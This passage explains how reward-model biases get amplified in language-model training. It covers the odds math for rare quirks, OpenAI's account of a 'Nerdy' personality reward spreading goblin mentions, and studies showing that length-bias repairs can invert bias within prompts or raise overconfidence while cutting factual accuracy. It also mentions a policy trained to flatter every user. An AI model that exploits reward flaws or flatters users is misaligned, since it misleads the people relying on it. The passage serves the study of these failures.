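A feature that is too rare to matter in ordinary responses can become common in a trained policy's responses. If 1 percent of responses contain a verbal quirk that adds 0.5 to the score, the quirk will hardly affect an average over a test set. But training with β = 0.1 multiplies the quirk's odds by e⁵, or about 148, which would raise its frequency from 1 to 60 percent.

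OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's chatbots increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest. Investigators compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured outputs with the words in 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so replacing only the words would have been a stricter test.

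OpenAI removed that reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then the habit had spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.5 had already started training on data with many of these words. Fixing a reward doesn't change the policies already trained on it or the text they have generated.

Best-of-N sampling can check a repaired reward model with little compute. A policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Fein and colleagues used 64 responses per prompt. On general questions, their length repair reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward within each prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five reward models, an automatic judge that adjusts for length also rated the chosen responses higher after the repair. On mathematics questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8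 percent.

Measuring within each prompt matters because a policy chooses between responses to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested an earlier repair that estimates how scores rise with length across a whole dataset and subtracts the trend. On general questions, the average size of the correlation between score and length over all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, all four newer reward models now favoured shorter responses, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the repair.

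A repair to the reward can also fix its target but make the model worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model on a reward that subtracted a penalty for each token. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty left both roughly unchanged. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so testing only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the damage.

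They also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can reliably rule this out. In a simplified version of their argument, each response has three features: length, confidence and quality. People want only quality, but the reward model adds up all three, and the repair removes length. If the features follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in the untrained policy's responses, the repair changes the trained policy's average quality by

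−ρ/β,

where ρ is the correlation between length and quality in the untrained policy's responses. With β = 1, average quality falls by 0.5 if ρ is 0.5 and rises by 0.5 if ρ is −0.5. When ρ is positive, the old reward for length had been pulling quality up with it. The fixed test set contains other responses, so every score on it is the same in both cases. Average confidence can shift in the same way if it correlates with length.

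Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to show a clean repair. They recommend testing both the original and the repaired reward model with best-of-N sampling or a short training run, starting from at least two policies of different origin. The tester should record correctness as well as length, confidence and agreement with users, and the measure of correctness shouldn't depend on the reward model. Even then, the repair could have changed a feature that nobody measured.

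Credit weights also need to be compared with effects again on the new responses, because both may have changed. The policy's responses should be compared with rewritten versions of themselves, as well as with each other. If training has made the policy flatter every user, two of its responses will no longer differ in flattery, so flattery will contribute nothing to the margin between them, even though removing the praise from either one could still lower its score by 0.8.
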